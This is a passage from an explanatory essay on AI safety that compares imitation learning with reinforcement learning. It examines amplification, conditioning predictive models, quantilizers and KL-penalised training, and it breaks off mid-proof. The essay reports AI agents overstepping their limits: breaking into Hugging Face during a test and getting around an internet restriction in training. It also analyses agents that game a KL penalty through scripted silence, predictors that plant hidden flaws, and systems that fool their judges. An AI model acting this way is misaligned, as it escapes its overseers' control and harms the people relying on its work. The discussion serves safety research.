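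Later papers try to make this sampling more efficient by choosing where the revisions start. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) restarts the text at points where the model's prediction of what comes next is uncertain, since those are more likely to be real decisions. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) also uses the model's uncertainty to guide this kind of sampling.

These methods do not need a reward, but they imitate people less faithfully. If a clerk grants 75% of refunds of a certain kind, an imitator that raises the clerk's probabilities to the fourth power will grant nearly 99% of them. This added consistency may be harmless, but the most likely answer is not always the best one, and if most people make a certain mistake, the imitator will make it even more often.

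### Long jobs

Almost all of this evidence comes from problems a model can solve in one reply. Much of the work people want from AI takes many steps, such as finding a bug in a large program, changing the code, running it and trying again. Neither Yue and colleagues nor Karan and Du tested models on such tasks. Yue and colleagues suggest that RL might add more there, because the model would get new information from its environment as it worked.

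The distinction between learning new skills and using old ones better also matters less on long jobs. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about one attempt in 38,000. If RL raises its reliability to 99%, it will finish 37% of attempts. RL arguably taught the model nothing new, since it could already do every step, but it made the model useful for the job.

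Mistakes usually matter less in real jobs, because a worker can notice and fix them. R1-Zero developed a habit of checking its work, which should help. Even so, repeated sampling is a poor substitute for reliability when each attempt takes hours or has lasting effects, such as deleting a customer's files.

Early results on software work were modest. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model repairs faults in real programs, R1 solved 49.2% of the problems. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary chat model, built on the same base model, solved 42.0%. The gap was wider on AIME, at 79.8% to 39.2%. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company had done little RL on software tasks because each attempt took so long to check. The chat model had also been trained with some RL, so the comparison doesn't measure what prediction alone could do. An OpenAI audit in February 2026 also found faulty checks in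 many of SWE-bench Verified's harder items.

DeepSeek had similar trouble with writing, where there is no reliable rule for judging correctness. When it used another model to score the answers, too much training raised R1's scores while its programming got worse. DeepSeek therefore relied on supervised examples for much of this work and limited RL with the scoring model to a few hundred steps. Imitation is likely to stay competitive longest on work such as a clerk's letters, where good examples are plentiful and success is hard to measure.

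### Who wrote the text?

Comparing base models with RL-trained models is an imperfect test of human imitation because base models don't learn only from people. DeepSeek says it didn't deliberately add synthetic text when it trained V3-Base, but it found many answers written by OpenAI's models on the web pages it used. The base model may have gained some of its ability from those answers. Ai2 went further with Olmo 3, adding worked examples of step-by-step reasoning before the base model was finished.

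This could distort the results in two ways. A base model may look stronger than human text alone would make it, because its training data includes the output of RL-trained systems. RL may then appear to add little, because some of what it would have added was already in that data.

DeepSeek tested whether RL can improve a model's reasoning without examples from an earlier reasoning model. It used Qwen2-Math-7B, which was released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, so the web couldn't yet have contained that kind of AI reasoning when the model was trained. After RL, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, compared with 7.9% and 4.6% for the version its makers had trained to follow instructions. RL can therefore teach a model to reason better without such examples, although ordinary AI-written text could still have been in the data.

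Some of the other experiments start from models that are further from human imitation. One of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested had already been trained to imitate R1 before its RL began. Its result helps us judge what RL adds to an existing system, but not how good an imitator of people would be.

A cleaner experiment would train a large base model only on text that people wrote, then train one copy further on human demonstrations and another with RL, at equal cost. Text from before 2020 would be almost free of AI writing, but there is less of it, and it doesn't cover later events. None of the work described here includes such an experiment at the scale of a leading model.

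### Frontier training in late 2026

*Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* notes that companies typically make frontier reasoning models by applying RL to a base model. The leading companies don't publish how much of their computing power they use for RL. Olmo 3's RL took less computing power than its pre-training, but that is weak evidence about a company with far more computing power and many more tasks to train on.

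No leading laboratory is known to offer a top system trained by prediction alone. A partial exception from early 2025 is Mistral Small 3, a model with 24 billion parameters. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of reasoning models, reports that Mistral trained it without RL or synthetic data and that it competed with Llama 3.3, a model nearly three times its size. But the survey describes it as an early-stage model that others could refine, and even in early 2025 it wasn't competing with the strongest systems. Companies still publish base models, mostly as starting points for more training.

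Developers have therefore favored agents, as Dai expected, but for a different reason. He thought accurate imitation would cost too much. Instead, developers paid to train models that roughly imitate people in general, then added RL because it made the models more useful.

Developers have also begun to treat RL as a source of danger. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI then paused for two weeks the RL training meant to prepare its latest models for release. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it kept its largest planned RL run on hold until August 28.

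A second pause followed in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that an agent got around a restriction on internet access during a training run and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools.

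These decisions show that OpenAI saw the immediate risk in RL, where a model may be running programs and sending messages before anyone has finished testing it. A model in pre-training doesn't do this. The September pause covered tools in general, though, so it wasn't a judgment on RL alone. Neither pause is evidence that OpenAI thought a pure imitator could do the same work. It restarted its largest RL run in August, and after the September incident it said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards.

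## Can imitated people be made more capable than the people they copy?

Developers add reinforcement learning to language models because it makes them more capable. They would have less reason to do so if an imitator could exceed human ability without having a goal of its own. Researchers have suggested several ways to build such an imitator, such as running copies faster or giving the imitated people tools and assistants. Most of these methods weaken the original reason for trusting an imitator, which is that it does only what a person would do.

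### Faster copies, and more of them

Running an imitator faster doesn't change what it decides or shorten its wait for things that happen at normal speed. Suppose a complaint takes the clerk in the furniture shop 20 days, including two days of waiting for the customer to send a photograph. A copy that works 100 times as fast would do the other 18 days of work in 0.18 days but still wait two days for the photograph, so it would finish about nine times as fast as he does. Because of that wait, even a much faster copy couldn't finish more than ten times as fast.

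Extra copies help most when a job divides into separate parts, or when somebody can recognize a good answer. If the clerk can't find a fault in the shop's website because he has never learned to program, 300 copies of him will probably fail too. Cohen's plan relied mainly on running many copies, though he never settled how many it would take.

Long runs of an imitated person are less safe than short ones, because they take the copy beyond anything in the record of human behavior. People sometimes imagine running a copy of a trusted person at a million times normal speed for a year, which would give the copy a million years to think. The AI safety researcher Cole Wyeth has pointed out that even a thousand years would be hard to imitate faithfully. Nobody has lived that long, so it isn't clear what a faithful imitation would do. Many short runs avoid this problem, but Wyeth expected them to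 be much less capable than the alternatives.

### Averaging out people's mistakes

A model trained on many people can outperform all of them if they make different mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained chess models on online games from Lichess by players below a certain rating. The models were given the moves and result of each game, but not the board, the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned from players rated up to 1000 and another from players rated up to 1300. Both played at about 1500 when the temperature was close to zero, a setting that makes a model nearly always choose its most likely move. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, didn't surpass those players.

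The low temperature is essential. Without it, a model that predicts a group of players perfectly and samples from its predictions plays the average of their policies. Its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best player's. Zhang and colleagues prove this assuming that every player is equally likely to have chosen the move in any given position. They leave open whether a model could do better if some players are more likely than others to meet the positions they understand.

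Always choosing the most likely move works like a vote among the players being imitated. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, while the other 60% are spread evenly over six different blunders. A model that samples from its predictions plays the best move 40% of the time, while one that always picks the most likely move plays it every time. But if the other 60% all make the same blunder, the second model makes that blunder every time.

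In the chess experiment, the vote helped a lot in a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than five points in some positions. This fits the fact that weak players often lose by playing sensibly until they make one large blunder.

It's less clear why the third model failed. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in the same way. They did find less variety among the moves in higher-rated games, but they could measure this only in positions that occurred more than 100 times, which left out most of the middle of the game.

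Voting also helps outside chess. Lower temperatures improved language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions, and Karan and Du later got much larger gains in mathematics by favoring likely answers. But Zhang and colleagues warn that removing errors doesn't show that a model can find solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

Voting also makes imitators less safe. Cohen's asking rule keeps an imitator from taking any action unaided more often than the demonstrator would, and voting removes that limit. Suppose a plan takes ten steps, and the most popular choice at each step has a 40% probability among people. A person would follow the whole plan about once in 9,500 attempts, but the voting imitator follows it every time. It also loses any caution that only a minority shows, as when one clerk in ten would refuse to send a misleading letter.

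### Better tools

With the separate predictor Dai suggests, the imitated people would not have to rely on their own guesses about the world. Cohen's household could have such a predictor on its computer while the system records the household's behavior. The imitator would then learn when the household consults the predictor and how it uses the answers. Once in use, the imitator would send its own questions to the real predictor.

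Christiano made a similar suggestion about physical tasks. In his essay on Arbital, he considers a person who operates a machine by remote control, so that the person's outputs have the same format as the machine's. Many robots do things that a person would find very difficult to do by remote control. He proposes that one AI handle basic movements while the person decides how to combine them. Recordings of the person's choices can then train another AI to combine movements the same way.

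Tools can make an imitator much more useful without changing how it learns from people. But they also let it search through far more options than a person could, and wider searches tend to pick options that the tool overrates. Suppose the clerk uses a tool to predict what share of customers each letter will bring back. Every letter actually brings back 20%, and the tool's errors have a standard deviation of five percentage points. If he tests three letters, the top prediction will be about 24%. If he tests 1,000, it will be about 36%, though that letter is no better than the rest.

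Choosing letters by predicted profit can also bring back the dangers of an agent, even when the predictions are accurate. A clerk who reads three letters before choosing will notice if one of them makes a false threat. If he instead presses a button that writes the letters and chooses one for him, nobody will notice the threat, and a perfect imitator would press the button as often as he does. Tools are therefore safest when a person thinks of the options and reads them before choosing, but this gives up most of the advantage of searching through many options.

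### Imitating a person who has assistants

Christiano's larger proposal was to use earlier imitators as the assistants. In this process, which researchers call *amplification*, a person works with AI assistants, a new imitator learns to copy what they do together, and copies of that imitator become the assistants in the next round.

Suppose Anna is a researcher who spends an hour on each question she receives. One round would work as follows.

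1. Engineers record Anna answering questions alone and train imitator 0, which can do about an hour of her work.
2. Anna receives a harder question. She divides it into ten smaller ones, gives each to a copy of imitator 0, and combines their answers into her own. She has now used 11 hours of work, including her own hour.
3. Engineers record many such answers and train imitator 1 to predict Anna's final answer directly from the question.
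4. Ten copies of imitator 1 replace the old assistants.

In the next round, each assistant's answer represents 11 hours of work, so Anna's answer represents 111. One more round takes the total to 1,111 hours, more than half a working year. Nobody gives the system a goal at any stage, because each imitator only predicts what Anna would answer with the help she had.

Errors can grow just as quickly. Suppose each imitator adds a 1% chance of error, Anna makes no mistakes, and one wrong answer from an assistant spoils the result. The last column below assumes instead that Anna asks three assistants every question and accepts the majority answer, and that their errors are independent.

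| Imitator | Anna's work it stands for | Chance of a right answer | Chance with a vote on each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 11 hours | 90% | 98.7% |
| 2 | 111 hours | 33% | 98.5% |
| 3 | 1,111 hours | 0.001% | 98.3% |

Voting keeps the process useful in this example only because the errors are independent. Copies of one imitator will often make the same mistake for the same reason, and if all three assistants share a false belief, voting won't correct it. In practice Anna might notice some wrong answers, but that gets harder with each round because the assistants' answers rest on more work that she hasn't seen.

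Amplification also needs a lot of human time. If engineers need 10,000 recorded answers in each round, and each takes Anna an hour, every round takes about five years of full-time work. Many people could share the work, but an agent that trains against an automatic checker needs no human time to produce its attempts. Imitator 1 also has to produce directly what took Anna and her assistants 11 hours. If it can't, it will copy the form of the answer but lose some of the thought behind it.

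Hubinger thinks a real person with real copies of himself as assistants would very likely be both safe and superhuman, though probably not fully competitive. But if all we know about a model is that it appears to behave like the person, he considers it clearly unsafe to amplify and probably unsafe even to train. Such a model might be pursuing some other objective that happens to produce similar behavior. Amplification would then have many copies of that model answer each other's questions.

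Hubinger would prefer to find a kind of model that really is trying to imitate the amplified person and that, by its nature, wouldn't become dangerous in pursuing that aim. An ordinary agent with this aim might seize computers to make its imitation more accurate. Hubinger hopes to prevent that by defining the objective over the model's own actions instead of the state of the world, so that gaining resources has no value in itself. He acknowledges that this isn't enough on its own, and nobody has yet shown how to train such a model.

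Yudkowsky's reply to this plan resembles Dai's argument about timing. He expects somebody to build a dangerous AI by easier means many years before anyone can make accurate copies that can safely do huge amounts of work. He thinks the imperfect copies available sooner would be deadly if developers scaled them up to do that much work.

### Asking a predictor for work that nobody has done

A base model predicts what many kinds of writer would produce, so a user can prompt it to imitate a better writer than any in its data. The prompt might be the title page of a paper by a great mathematician, or by a research institute that has worked on a problem for thirty years. This requires no further training and relies on what the model has learned about how good work differs from mediocre work.

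*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and others, describes a limit on how capable imitated people can be made, and better prediction would not remove it. As the requested work gets better, it becomes less likely that a human wrote it. At some point the most likely author is an AI, and an accurate predictor will write what that AI would write.

Suppose the prompt describes a paper from 2040, and the model expects people to write 90% of that year's papers and AI systems to write the other 10%.

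| Share of human papers this good | Share of AI papers this good | Chance that the author is human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 5 | 82% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 8% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 20 | 0.02% |

This can be dangerous even if the predictor has no goals of its own. If it expects many future AI systems to be hostile, it may produce a paper with a hidden flaw, because that's what a hostile author would write. Human reviewers might miss the flaw because the paper is beyond what people can do, which is also why they wanted it.

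One remedy is to describe a world without advanced AI, for example by dating the paper 2015. But the model may infer that the date is false and that a later AI wrote the paper. Suppose only one person in a billion could have written the paper in 2015, while one in 10,000 documents dated 2015 was really written by a later AI, and one in 20 of those is good enough. The odds are then 5,000 to 1 that an AI wrote it. Conditioning is therefore most useful within the range of human ability. It can turn a model of ordinary writers into a model of excellent ones, which is a large gain for most jobs, but asking for much more makes it doubtful that the model is still imitating a person.

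### When there is nobody to copy

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks a deeper weakness of imitation is that people keep learning and a trained imitator doesn't. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving throughout its existence, and explains that most current AI systems lack it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives the example that praising a model during a chat doesn't change its parameters. The article adds that this is good for now, since a model that learned from all its users could easily pick up racism from some of them.

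In 2025, Byrnes discussed this with Wyeth, who had proposed a scheme related to amplification called adversarially robust augmentation and distillation. Byrnes agreed that imitation could capture a snapshot of a person but doubted that it could capture how the person works something out over weeks and months. If he is right, every round of amplification replaces somebody who can learn with something that can't. He thought the first replacement would lose more ability than the scheme could recover.

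He gave the example of a world in which nobody had ever played Go. An imitator would have no games to copy, but AlphaZero, a successor to the self-taught program AlphaGo Zero, could still learn to play. Similarly, our ancestors invented language with no speakers to imitate.

Wyeth replied that people learn, so a good enough imitation of a person should learn too. He wanted better methods of imitation that would stay faithful for longer and learn the way people do, rather than an imitator that is trained and then given some other objective to learn from. He argued that someone will have to solve continual learning before language models can match people in general, and that the solution would probably work for imitators too.

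Byrnes proposed a test case in which engineers train AlphaZero at chess until it reaches a rating of 2500, then stop. They train a language-model-style network on the whole record of AlphaZero's improvement, freeze the network, and have it try to continue the improvement to 3500. Byrnes was sure this would fail. Wyeth at first agreed, but after Byrnes clarified that he included future methods of imitation, Wyeth thought it could work if the imitator could play about as many practice games as AlphaZero would.

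The writer Gwern Branwen described how a language model might do something similar for Go. The model could write out a position with an estimated value for each move, imagine the 14 most promising moves and the 14 best replies to each, and then revise its estimates. He thought the resulting 200 or so positions would fit into the text a leading model could read at once. Training the model to predict the revised estimates would improve its play, and the model could repeat the process indefinitely. Byrnes did not particularly object, but he noted that the design changes the model's parameters as it runs, and that the model learns from its own search rather than from a demonstrator.

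He thought this distinction mattered for safety. If a model learns Pac-Man from people who are nice to the ghosts, and then keeps learning by trying to raise its score, it will soon stop being nice to them. An argument that pure imitators are safe doesn't apply to an imitator that goes on learning from something else.

### Can a model imitate learning itself?

Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, restated the objection as a claim about frozen networks. He imagines a program that learns an Atari game through reinforcement learning, and an imitator trained on a record of the program's first million steps, which cover its progress from random to skilled play. He then asks whether the imitator, with its weights frozen, would keep improving over another ten million steps, as the program would.

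He says it won't. The program improves by changing its own parameters, while the frozen imitator would have to reproduce the effect of millions of such changes without changing any of its own. He grants that an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power could do this, because it could find the program among all possible programs and run it, but a real network can only learn the closest approximation that a network of its kind can compute. He adds that this doesn't mean language models are stupid or can't lead to superintelligence.

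Several readers answered that a language model can write notes to itself, which become part of the text it reads next. This lets it build on earlier thoughts even though its parameters are fixed. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment about linear algebra, whose concepts depend heavily on each other. Developers remove every trace of the subject from a model's training data, then give the trained model several textbooks to read. He predicts that it won't be able to answer tricky questions that go beyond the books, because for each new word it has to make sense of the textbooks again from the same starting point, and its notes only add to the text it has to interpret.

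One reader agreed that current models would fail but thought the prediction was too pessimistic about better models, which could learn to write explanations that suit their own way of reading and try a different explanation when one didn't help. Nobody in the discussion knew of anyone who had run the experiment.

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. He imagines a long series of intelligent adults who have never seen linear algebra trying to invent it in one-hour shifts, communicating only through notes. He thinks they would fail, because each would need far more than an hour to absorb what the others had written. This is also an objection to amplification, which divides long projects into short pieces of work. Scientists do pass on their discoveries in writing, but each new scientist spends years learning to use them.

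Another reader thought Byrnes was blaming imitation for a limit of the standard network design. A network with 100 layers can carry out only about 100 learning steps in a row while producing one word, however much text it has read. This limit would also apply to a network trained by reinforcement learning. A network with a memory that it updates as it reads wouldn't have it, though training such a network could be difficult.

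In a small demonstration that such a network can imitate learning, a reader trained one to copy a standard strategy for playing several slot machines, which favors machines that have paid well or that the player has rarely tried. The training covered 50 plays, and the frozen network continued to learn successfully up to the 100th. This shows that a frozen imitator can carry out a simple learning rule for longer than its training examples did. But the strategy only requires remembering how often each machine has been tried and how much it has paid. Learning a new science requires remembering vastly more, and Byrnes doubts that any network would learn to do that in practice.

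The published experiments are hard to interpret. In several, researchers trained a network on the learning histories of reinforcement-learning agents and found that it improved during use without any change to its parameters. Byrnes objects that the network may have learned the good strategies that appear late in those histories rather than how to discover strategies. If you watch a friend spend an hour finding a monster's weak point in a video game, you can then beat that monster quickly, but you are no better at finding weak points.

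Byrnes proposes cutting off the training history before the teaching agent has finished improving, then checking whether the student surpasses everything it saw. A reader thought one of the experiments had already shown this, but after Byrnes questioned the graph, the reader agreed he had misread it. The reader also described another system that trained on artificial tasks and then adapted to unfamiliar ones, though it didn't beat good agents trained specifically for the unfamiliar tasks.

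Language models now do many programming jobs that take a person eight hours, which usually involves learning something about an unfamiliar program. One reader pointed out that Byrnes's argument could have been used ten years ago to predict that they never would. Byrnes answered that such a job requires no real learning from someone who has already read two billion lines of code. This is plausible, but it makes his claim hard to test with ordinary work. Useful evidence would come from fields that the training data doesn't cover at all.

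His objection seems right about today's frozen models over long periods, but nobody has shown that it holds for every possible imitator. Cohen wanted copies that could watch computers and write ordinary programs, and they could do much of that with what the household already knew. The objection is much more serious for an imitator that has to invent a new science or keep up with agents that are inventing one.

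### What would a learning imitator learn from?

If engineers do build an imitator that changes its own parameters as it works, it will have many new ideas, and something has to determine which ones it keeps. People can't check them all without losing the benefit of its speed. Byrnes argues that if the system keeps whatever seems right to it, its errors will accumulate, and that if it keeps whatever gets results, it is on the way to becoming an agent. The human record also becomes a smaller part of what shaped the system as it learns more. If it adds as much new material each year as it started with, only a tenth of the total will be from people after nine years.

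Others in the 2026 discussion were more hopeful. One participant pointed out that people interpret new experiences in light of the values they already have, which often strengthens those values. A learning imitator might do the same, and its developers could keep training it to have a good character as it learned.

Byrnes thought this training would gradually stop working. Telling a language model to be honest works because, in human writing, people who promise honesty are usually honest. A model that has moved far from human writing may no longer make that connection. Developers could use a fixed copy of the original model as a judge, but he expected that strong pressure to satisfy the judge would lead the system to find ways of fooling it, and that weak pressure would not stop the drift.

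## Can an agent pursue rewards while staying close to human behaviour?

A system that learns from results can drift from human behaviour without limit. One compromise is to train an agent for reward but restrict how far it can depart from an imitator. Designers can let the agent choose only among the best actions a person might take, or penalize it for behaving differently from the imitator.

### Choosing among the best things a person might do

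Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed the first form and called it a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the probability that a person would take each action. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of those at random, favouring those the person takes more often.

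Suppose the furniture shop builds a quantilizer with q = 0.1 from a perfect imitator of its clerk, and ranks his possible replies to a complaint by predicted profit.

| Reply | Predicted profit | Clerk | Quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False promise | $50 | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Apology and voucher | $40 | 4% | 40% | 0 |
| Refund and discount | $30 | 15% | 50% | 0 |
| Plain refund | $20 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
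| Refusal | $5 | 30% | 0 | 0 |

The best tenth of the clerk's behavior includes all of the false promises, all of the vouchers and a third of the discounts. The quantilizer's average predicted profit is $36 a letter, compared with $18.10 for the clerk and $50 for an agent that always takes the most profitable action. It makes ten times as many false promises as the clerk does, which is the most that sampling from his best tenth allows.

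The limit holds in general because keeping a fraction q of the distribution can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/q. Let γ(a) be the base probability of action a, let Q(a) be the quantilizer's probability, and let c(a) be the harm the action does, which is never less than zero. Then:

expected harm = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ [γ(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

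If q is 0.01 and the person's expected harm is 0.0001, the quantilizer's is at most 0.01. The method's main attraction is that this limit holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful. Taylor also proved that quantilizing gets the most reward of any method that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was for the person.

MIRI adds that a quantilizer may be less likely than some other cautious designs to delegate its work to a dangerous agent. An agent designed only to get a good enough result might build a maximizer, since that is an effective way to get such a result. A quantilizer would rarely build one if people rarely do.

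### What the bound requires

The bound compares the quantilizer with the imitator, so it protects people only if the imitator is safe. If the clerk never threatens customers but his imitator does so in 1% of letters, and threats are profitable, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will send only threats. Giving threats a 1% probability would barely raise the imitator's log loss, so training would do little to correct it.

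The bound also assumes that harm accumulates from bad actions, rather than from failing to take good ones. Suppose the clerk sometimes warns a customer about a dangerous chair, which prevents injuries but brings in no money. A quantilizer that ranks letters by profit may never send the warning. *when to use quantilization*, a post that restates Taylor's results, therefore requires that the system not reduce the frequency of large benefits that its goal doesn't measure. If unmeasured effects can be very good as well as very bad, only exact imitation has a guarantee. Even where the bound applies, the post recommends quantilizing over imitation only if some fairly common actions do much better than the average action.

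MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. They have a related problem with long projects. Suppose a fraud takes three steps and the clerk takes each one 10% of the time, so he commits the whole fraud once in 1,000 projects. A quantilizer that applies q = 0.1 at each step could commit it every time. To keep the tenfold limit, it has to choose among complete projects instead of single steps.

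In a discussion of the method, one participant asked what happens if the imitator is very accurate. It may predict the person's action with near certainty, which leaves the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. Another participant suggested asking what the person would have done if the room had been slightly colder, or if some random word had just come to mind. That would restore some variety, though it would also include decisions that are worse for no good reason.

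### What the agent gives up

A quantilizer is unlikely to do anything that a person would almost never do. Suppose a job consists of 20 yes-or-no choices, and the clerk is equally likely to get each one right or wrong. The clerk averages 10 right answers, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 averages 15.7. To get nearly all 20 right, q would have to be about one in a million, and the limit on expected harm would then be a million times the harm expected from the clerk.

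The simplest way to build something like a quantilizer is to sample N actions from the imitator and take the best one, as a commenter on *explained simply quantilizers* suggests. This makes no action more than N times as likely, so the harm is at most N times the imitator's. The benefit grows much more slowly. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if quality follows a bell curve, the best of N samples is on average at most √(2 ln N) standard deviations better than a typical one. Raising N from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the permitted harm by 100 but raises the actual average only from about 2.5 standard deviations to 3.9.

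Sampling 10,000 letters to send one also takes a lot of computation. Training a model to behave like a quantilizer from the start would take less, but an author at the research organization Forethought called this an open problem in a reply to readers.

### Paying for each departure

Developers of language models have mostly used the second form, KL-penalised RL. It trains the agent to maximize:

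expected reward − λ × KL(agent‖base policy)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, as β did in the shop's earlier example of rewarding refusals.

The penalty still rules out any action with zero probability under the base policy. But *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that language models usually give every token some probability, even if the probability of a whole passage is extremely small. The penalty therefore strictly forbids very little.

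If an agent always takes an action with a base probability of 0.001, the KL divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). Suppose λ is 1, the agent has 1,000 letters to write, and a pushy style earns an extra 0.1 per letter, or 100 in all. If the base policy gives the style a probability of 0.001 in every letter, the total penalty is about 6,900 and the agent won't use it. But a base model's predictions depend on what the text so far suggests about the writer, so after one pushy letter it may give a high probability to the rest being pushy too. The agent then gains 100 for a single penalty of about 6.9. Averaged over the letters, the penalty is only about 0.007 each, which looks like close imitation.

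Reward size also affects how far the policy can move from human behaviour. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and λ is 0.1, the best policy can make an action up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as before. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 never makes an action more than 100 times as likely.

The two methods become similar if the reward is an output's rank among the base policy's own outputs. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses such rewards, and with λ = 0.01, training raises the probability of only the top 5% of outputs. The formula for the best policy then implies that no output becomes more than about 100 times as likely as under the base policy. This gives much the same protection as a quantilizer with q = 0.01, and it depends just as heavily on the base policy being safe.

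### What an imitator can't rule out

In their 2025 conference paper *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues examined how the penalty works when the base policy is only a model of the people whose behavior is trusted. An agent that copies the model exactly incurs no penalty, but it also copies any threats that the model wrongly predicts people might make.

An ideal Bayesian imitator predicts with a weighted average of every possible program's predictions, giving shorter programs higher starting weights. It can't be sure what people would do in a situation its record of human behaviour doesn't cover, so it has to give some probability to things they would never do.

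The proof constructs the harmful candidates directly.

1. Take any candidate that predicts the clerk well.
2. Choose a simple event that has never happened, such as the first letter to mention an airship.
3. Write a second candidate that behaves exactly like the first until the event occurs, then does whatever earns nearly the highest possible reward.
4. Before the event, the two candidates make identical predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. The second has a lower weight only because its program is longer.

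If the extra instructions take n bits, the second candidate has at least 2⁻ⁿ times the weight of the first. The same is true for every candidate, so when the event occurs, candidates that predict a switch to pursuing reward hold at least a 2⁻ⁿ share of the imitator's weight. An agent that makes this switch therefore diverges from the imitator by at most n bits.

The extra instructions have to describe the goal, the event, a search for good plans and a number that the search uses. Suppose this takes 1,000 bits, or about 693 nats. That amount counts only once, so over a million later actions it averages less than 0.001 nats per action. The limit doesn't depend on how decent the clerk is, how long his record is or how long the agent runs.

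More data helps only because more of the simple events will already have happened. The simplest event that has never happened takes longer to describe as the record grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous collections of driving data.

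Other measures of distance can be worse. *Total variation distance* measures how much probability the agent moves but not how unlikely the new behavior was. With a limit of 1%, an agent could have a 1% chance of doing something the clerk would never do, even if the imitator was a perfect copy of him. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, only actions that maximize expected reward become more likely. This is a problem when maximizing the reward is dangerous, which is the case that concerns them.

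Their main theorem shows that a policy with nearly maximal reward exists within the limit, but it doesn't show that training would find it. Harm follows only if high reward requires harmful behavior and the agent is clever enough to discover it. A limit of a few nats over the agent's whole lifetime might still prevent the switch, but it would also prevent most useful departures from the imitator. Nobody can run the ideal imitator, but Cohen and colleagues argue that the result is still a warning, because the ideal imitator represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and better learning systems might come to resemble it.

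### The teacher who stopped talking

They tested part of the argument on a base model, Mixtral-8x7B. The agent wrote the teacher's side of a conversation, and the unmodified model wrote the student's. A separate program scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and that score was the agent's reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual penalty, a fixed amount per nat of KL divergence, but couldn't find a good setting. The agent either ignored the penalty once it found a rewarding strategy or never learned anything. They then built a network that could not exceed a total KL budget for the whole conversation, which makes the restriction firmer than common industry practice. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10, and discarded one of the four because it hadn't learned to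 earn much reward.

The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and a silent exchange took up very little of the conversation, so the agents could collect many of these rewards. They used most of their budget in the first few turns. Once both sides had been silent for a while, the base model assigned a high probability to more silence, so staying silent used almost none of the remaining budget. The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more turns. The 10-nat agents didn't have enough budget to make that switch, and they were only moderately successful at keeping the student quiet.

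Cohen and colleagues had another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compare pairs of conversations.

| Comparison | First judged better | First judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does only once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep saying nothing to a student who had just written, "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the model but further than that from the people the model imitates. Their guess is reasonable, but they didn't measure how often real teachers stay silent in this situation.

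With the total divergence budget fixed, the 10-nat agents were silent about as often in longer conversations as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agents were silent more often in longer ones. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

The experiment is small, and the teacher's silence is not a catastrophic outcome. The result supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into a simple pattern that people wouldn't follow, while incurring only a small penalty for departing from the imitator. It doesn't test the claim that strategies for getting nearly maximal reward are simple because they maximize reward, since silence is simple whether or not it earns reward, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge.

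One reader of the paper suggested checking whether a conversation looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole. A summary such as "the teacher ignored the student" would look odd even if each blank line looked normal. The reader noted that a penalty for departing from real people's behaviour would do this automatically, but nobody can calculate it without knowing the true probabilities of what people would do.

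### Keeping close to a more cautious imitator

To fix this, Cohen and colleagues would keep the KL limit but change the imitator. The new imitator would follow the earlier rule, giving each action the lowest probability that any plausible candidate gives it and asking the demonstrator when the candidates disagree.

In the earlier lawsuit example, an ordinary Bayesian imitator assigns threats a probability of about 6.6%, so an agent could make one while diverging from the imitator by only 2.7 nats. Under the cautious rule, threats have zero probability, so the divergence would be infinite.

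The general proof takes one step. As long as the true policy is among the plausible candidates, the lowest probability is never higher than the true one. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger result, so for every action:

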